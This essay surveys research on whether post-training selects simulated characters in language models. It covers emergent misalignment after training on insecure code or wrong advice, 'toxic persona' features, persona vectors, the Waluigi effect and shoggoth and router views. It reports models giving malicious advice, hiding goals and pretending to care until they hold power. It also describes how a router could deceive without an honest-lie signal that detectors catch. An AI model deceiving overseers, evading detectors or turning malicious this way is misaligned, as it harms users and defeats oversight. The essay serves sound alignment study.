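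The argument doesn't favour well-behaved characters either, since a schemer who hides its goal is also familiar from fiction. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded it. Because the opening words already implied a secret goal, the test shows which one was most readily available, but not whether the model had one.

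*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical response to the post, uses an idealized market to describe the change in simplicity. Programs called traders bet on what comes next, and more complex traders start with less money, so the market begins with an ordinary simplicity prior. After the market has processed a huge amount of human text, most of the money belongs to traders that predict people well, including some very complex ones. Post-training then mainly moves money between traders that are already rich. A rule such as "before this date people behave normally, and afterwards Claude is always helpful" incurs a penalty that the essay calls a "Grue tax", after Goodman's colour that changes at a certain time.

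In this language, a character can have a short description because it is common in the text or because its structure is simple. If one character in 1,000 is cruel, an efficient code uses about 10 bits to specify cruelty, and making cruel characters 16 times as common reduces that to about six. As for structure, "malicious only when writing Python" needs a longer description than "malicious" because it adds a condition to the trait. Evidence that training reuses characters does not by itself show which reason applies.

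### The Waluigi effect

A character's opposite may be almost as easy to specify as the character. Cleo Nardo argued this in a 2023 post, *The Waluigi Effect*, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Specifying an honest, polite and helpful assistant takes many bits, but once a prompt or training has supplied them, specifying its opposite takes only a few more. In symbols, K(opposite | character) is small even if K(opposite) is large.

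If describing a character's opposite takes five more bits than describing the character, the opposite starts with 1/32 of the character's weight. An opposite that misbehaves openly loses this weight after a few polite replies. Helpful replies never rule out an opposite that pretends to be helpful, because it gives the same replies as the sincere character until it stops pretending. A single malicious reply does rule out the sincere character, so Nardo concluded that conversations tend to drift towards the opposite and stay there.

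The conclusion is too strong if a character keeps one identity throughout a conversation. The probability that a pretender ever reveals itself can't exceed the probability that it was there from the start, which is 1/33, or about 3%. Each helpful reply also makes a pretender slightly less likely, if a pretender might have revealed itself at that point. For the opposite character to take over most long conversations, the network would also have to assign probability to sincere characters turning bad partway through, as they sometimes do in fiction.

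A later experiment by Betley and colleagues looks like an example of the effect. They trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. Telling it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, was enough to make it behave like the evil Terminator of that film. But both versions of the character are famous, so the network could have learned each from text about the films without deriving one from the other.

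### What bad advice does to a model

Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an insecure answer. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the resulting misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and did not appear after training on secure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect did not require code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 other prompts. Training on wrong advice in any of the areas led to malicious, illegal or unethical suggestions, while training on correct advice did not. When asked for quick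 ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

"Give bad advice about cars" and "be malicious" would have fitted the training data equally well. As with the insecure code, simplicity could explain the broader behaviour, but so could frequency, if the pretraining text contains many malicious characters and few whose only fault is giving bad advice about cars.

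Another experiment comes closer to testing simplicity. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written reply. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it. But the starting frequency matters here too, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Training can quickly strengthen a malicious manner that appears in one reply in 100, but an equally simple manner that never appears gets no reward.

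Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for a cause of the misbehaviour inside GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then added each one to the network's activity to test its effect. Ten features controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained copies. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. Some of the retrained reasoning models also mentioned a character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona, in their written reasoning.

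This is good evidence that the training strengthened a feature the network had already learned from text about people. It doesn't show why the training strengthened that feature rather than another, because any feature that makes the wrong answers more probable lowers the training loss, whether it is common or simple.

The change was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps, each on four correct examples, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned when the examples were secure code, and 0.5% when they were correct health advice. Training, at least, can therefore move a model from a character to its opposite and back. The speed is consistent with training selecting between characters already present in the model, though a small change to any behaviour might be just as quick to undo.

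Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of persona features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in previously well-behaved models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source of the misaligned character, but showing that their number matters would require changing how often they appear and training again.

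### Traits and roles inside the network

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues described a way to find a trait such as malice or sycophancy in a network. Prompt the model to show the trait and record its average internal activity, do the same with prompts that suppress the trait, and subtract:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding the vector to the network's activity then makes the trait stronger.

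*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with seven billion parameters. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to behave in a certain way, so the prompts described a third person, such as someone called Alex who intends to cause harm. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, when the model's text was still too incoherent for the method to work. These early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, although they pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (it is 1 for identical directions).

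This supports the claim that post-training works with traits the network already represents. The order in which the traits appeared is more relevant to simplicity. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how common each trait is in the text and how simple it is as behaviour. Evil is both common online and simple, and humour requires subtler language skills, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. One could separate them by training small models on text in which a simple trait and a complicated one appear equally often.

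Other representations also carry over from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotional content from the activity of base models as accurately as from that of post-trained models. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model. But a network could represent emotions for many purposes without selecting a character to play.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the Assistant itself in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a swarm, and averaged the internal activity for each role. They looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant almost at the consultant end.

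Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions were enough to explain 70% of the variation between roles. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring the length of a character's description. If a few numbers roughly locate a role among the others, a rough description of that role is short when expressed in terms of the network's directions. The remaining 30% could still take many bits to describe, and the study did not measure how much the weights must change to make one role permanent. Another language model also helped write the list of roles, so the roles are probably familiar types.

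Lu and colleagues then steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with the direction that points toward the Assistant, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Their completions mentioned therapists and consultants more often, and spiritual callings less often, than they did without steering. The Assistant therefore seems to come from helpful human characters and to have become associated with AI later. The experiment doesn't show whether post-training favoured such characters because they are simple, because they are common, or because developers wanted a professional helper.

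A model's position along this direction also affects how safely it behaves. Prompts that assigned a harmful role got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without such a prompt. Keeping the model's activity along this direction within the Assistant's usual range cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the model's abilities. But distance from the Assistant only partly explains the harmful answers. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, yet the demon gave more harmful answers, as one would expect if behaviour depends on the particular character.

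### Adding characters to the pretraining text

The most direct way to test the effect of a character's prevalence is to change the training text. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues did this in 2026 by adding descriptions of AI systems that behave badly or well to the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. Because the researchers varied the amount of each kind of text, this is evidence that prevalence matters. It does not show whether a simpler character would have needed fewer added descriptions.

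*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that adding text about a desired character to pretraining may have little visible effect until post-training. At the end of pretraining, a model given such text from the start scored 52.1% on a test of the desired values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the eventual gap appeared only after post-training tied the Assistant to that character. On a separate test of risky AI behaviour, however, the model had already scored better throughout pretraining, by 3.9 points on average.

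This pattern fits the account of post-training as a choice among characters. Pretraining can make a character available without making the base model write as that character by default, since the model still has to predict every other kind of writer. If the added text mainly shortens the description of the desired character, the benefit will appear when post-training has to specify a character.

### Between the mask and the simulator

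None of this evidence rules out the network having goals of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views, from the network as a shoggoth that plays the Assistant for its own alien purposes to the network as an operating system that only runs the simulation. In a looser version of the operating-system view, post-training can add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking.

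A network with a router, a simple mechanism that decides which character speaks, lies between the extremes. Suppose that developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and switch to another character when boredom seems likely. The whole system then pursues engagement, even if none of its characters cares about it. Such a non-persona goal might add little to the network's description, because the router relies on existing characters for everything complicated. The goal would probably be crude and possible to guess from the training reward, unlike the alien purposes of a shoggoth.

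A router could also deceive people without a dishonest character. A network might be able to simulate Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If post-training rewards the network for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate an Alice who lies. It could instead learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so a detector based on the network's representation of lying might miss it. Researchers could train a model of each kind and test whether the same detector works on both.

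A network might also simulate a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, as the hero of *Breaking Bad* does. The Assistant would have no plan to change, so examining its current intentions would not reveal the later corruption. How likely this is again depends on which plots are common in the training text as well as on which are simple.

### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues looked for preferences in text outside the Assistant's turns. They wrote a user message that offered two tasks and let a coin flip decide between them. The task was to work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, or to write a program to find the amount of toxic chemicals in a city's water supply that would do the most harm if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the user reported the result, and the model had to continue it.

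Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and something else otherwise. To test whether the model just preferred the word "heads", the researchers paired each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it dislikes and assigned the sides of the coin both ways, which gave 50 versions. The model generally favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model stayed near 50%.

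A model that only predicted text as it did before post-training would have no basis for predicting that the coin would favour Claude. The result therefore counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which post-training changes only how the network represents the Assistant. The effect is also large, with odds of 88 to 1, or about 6.5 bits, in favour of heads.

It is much weaker evidence that the network has a goal of its own. The Assistant's traits might have spread to the network's other characters, including the user. Or the network might have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or post-training might have made the network avoid harmful text wherever it appears. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even when no Assistant is present, and "tails" leads towards similar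 text. One could test the third explanation with pairs of harmless tasks, one of which is dull.

Marks and colleagues' definition of agency also includes reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about a preferred outcome. A network can choose one word that suits Claude without doing either. A stronger test would let the continuation affect a later result, then change which words lead to that result. If the network had a goal, its choice of words should change accordingly, even when it writes as characters who don't care about the result.

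The way post-trained models behave outside dialogues is also some evidence against a shoggoth whose goals are always active. They usually produce the same kind of text there as base models, with no sign of a consistent aim. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. A shoggoth waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same text, so this is mostly evidence against versions of the view in which the shoggoth wouldn't wait.

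### Goals without characters, and longer training

Reinforcement learning can produce goal pursuit without simulated characters. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues trained networks with random initial weights to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. The networks were not trained on text, so they had no characters to reuse. But this result doesn't show what training favours when a network already contains thousands of simulated people.

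Whether simplicity favours a character could depend on the amount of training. In the invented example, a new agent with its own planner was 19,850 bits longer than a character. If the agent performs slightly better, and the improvement is worth a hundredth of a bit per training episode, the character loses its advantage after about two million episodes. If the character performs equally well, or can improve just as much with few extra bits, it keeps its advantage however long training lasts. Simplicity therefore favours characters most clearly when post-training is short and rewards things a person would do. Marks and colleagues expect characters to fit less well when an AI reads industrial sensors or runs hundreds of factories at once.

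They are unsure how far this has already gone. Post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025, and they did not find that the persona selection model became less useful, though this is an impression, not a measurement. Evidence on what post-training adds is mixed. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Minder and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, though those few could still include a router.

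*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model roughly describes current systems, but argues that it will fail as a plan for much more capable ones. A model that reasons at length can generate several answers, compare them and pick the best. The character affects which answers the model generates and picks, but the mechanism for searching and comparing need not belong to any character. Reinforcement learning improves that mechanism. If it made the model superintelligent, the network would have to extrapolate how the Assistant behaves in situations that no one in its training text has faced. The essay predicts that this extrapolation would depart from the values people would reach by growing wiser in ways they endorse, because the training is so unlike human learning.

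The forelimb comparison allows for a network that keeps reusing the machinery of a helpful character while training turns the network into something that no longer resembles that character. Bats and whales inherited the same forelimb bones, but bats fly with them and whales swim with them.

Some readers of the essay doubted that the change would be so abrupt. One pointed out that any way of making humans far more intelligent would face the same difficulty, since people have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either. Another expected the motives that developers strengthen during post-training to persist as the model becomes more capable. On that view, the greater danger is a character that only pretends to care and stops pretending once it has enough power.
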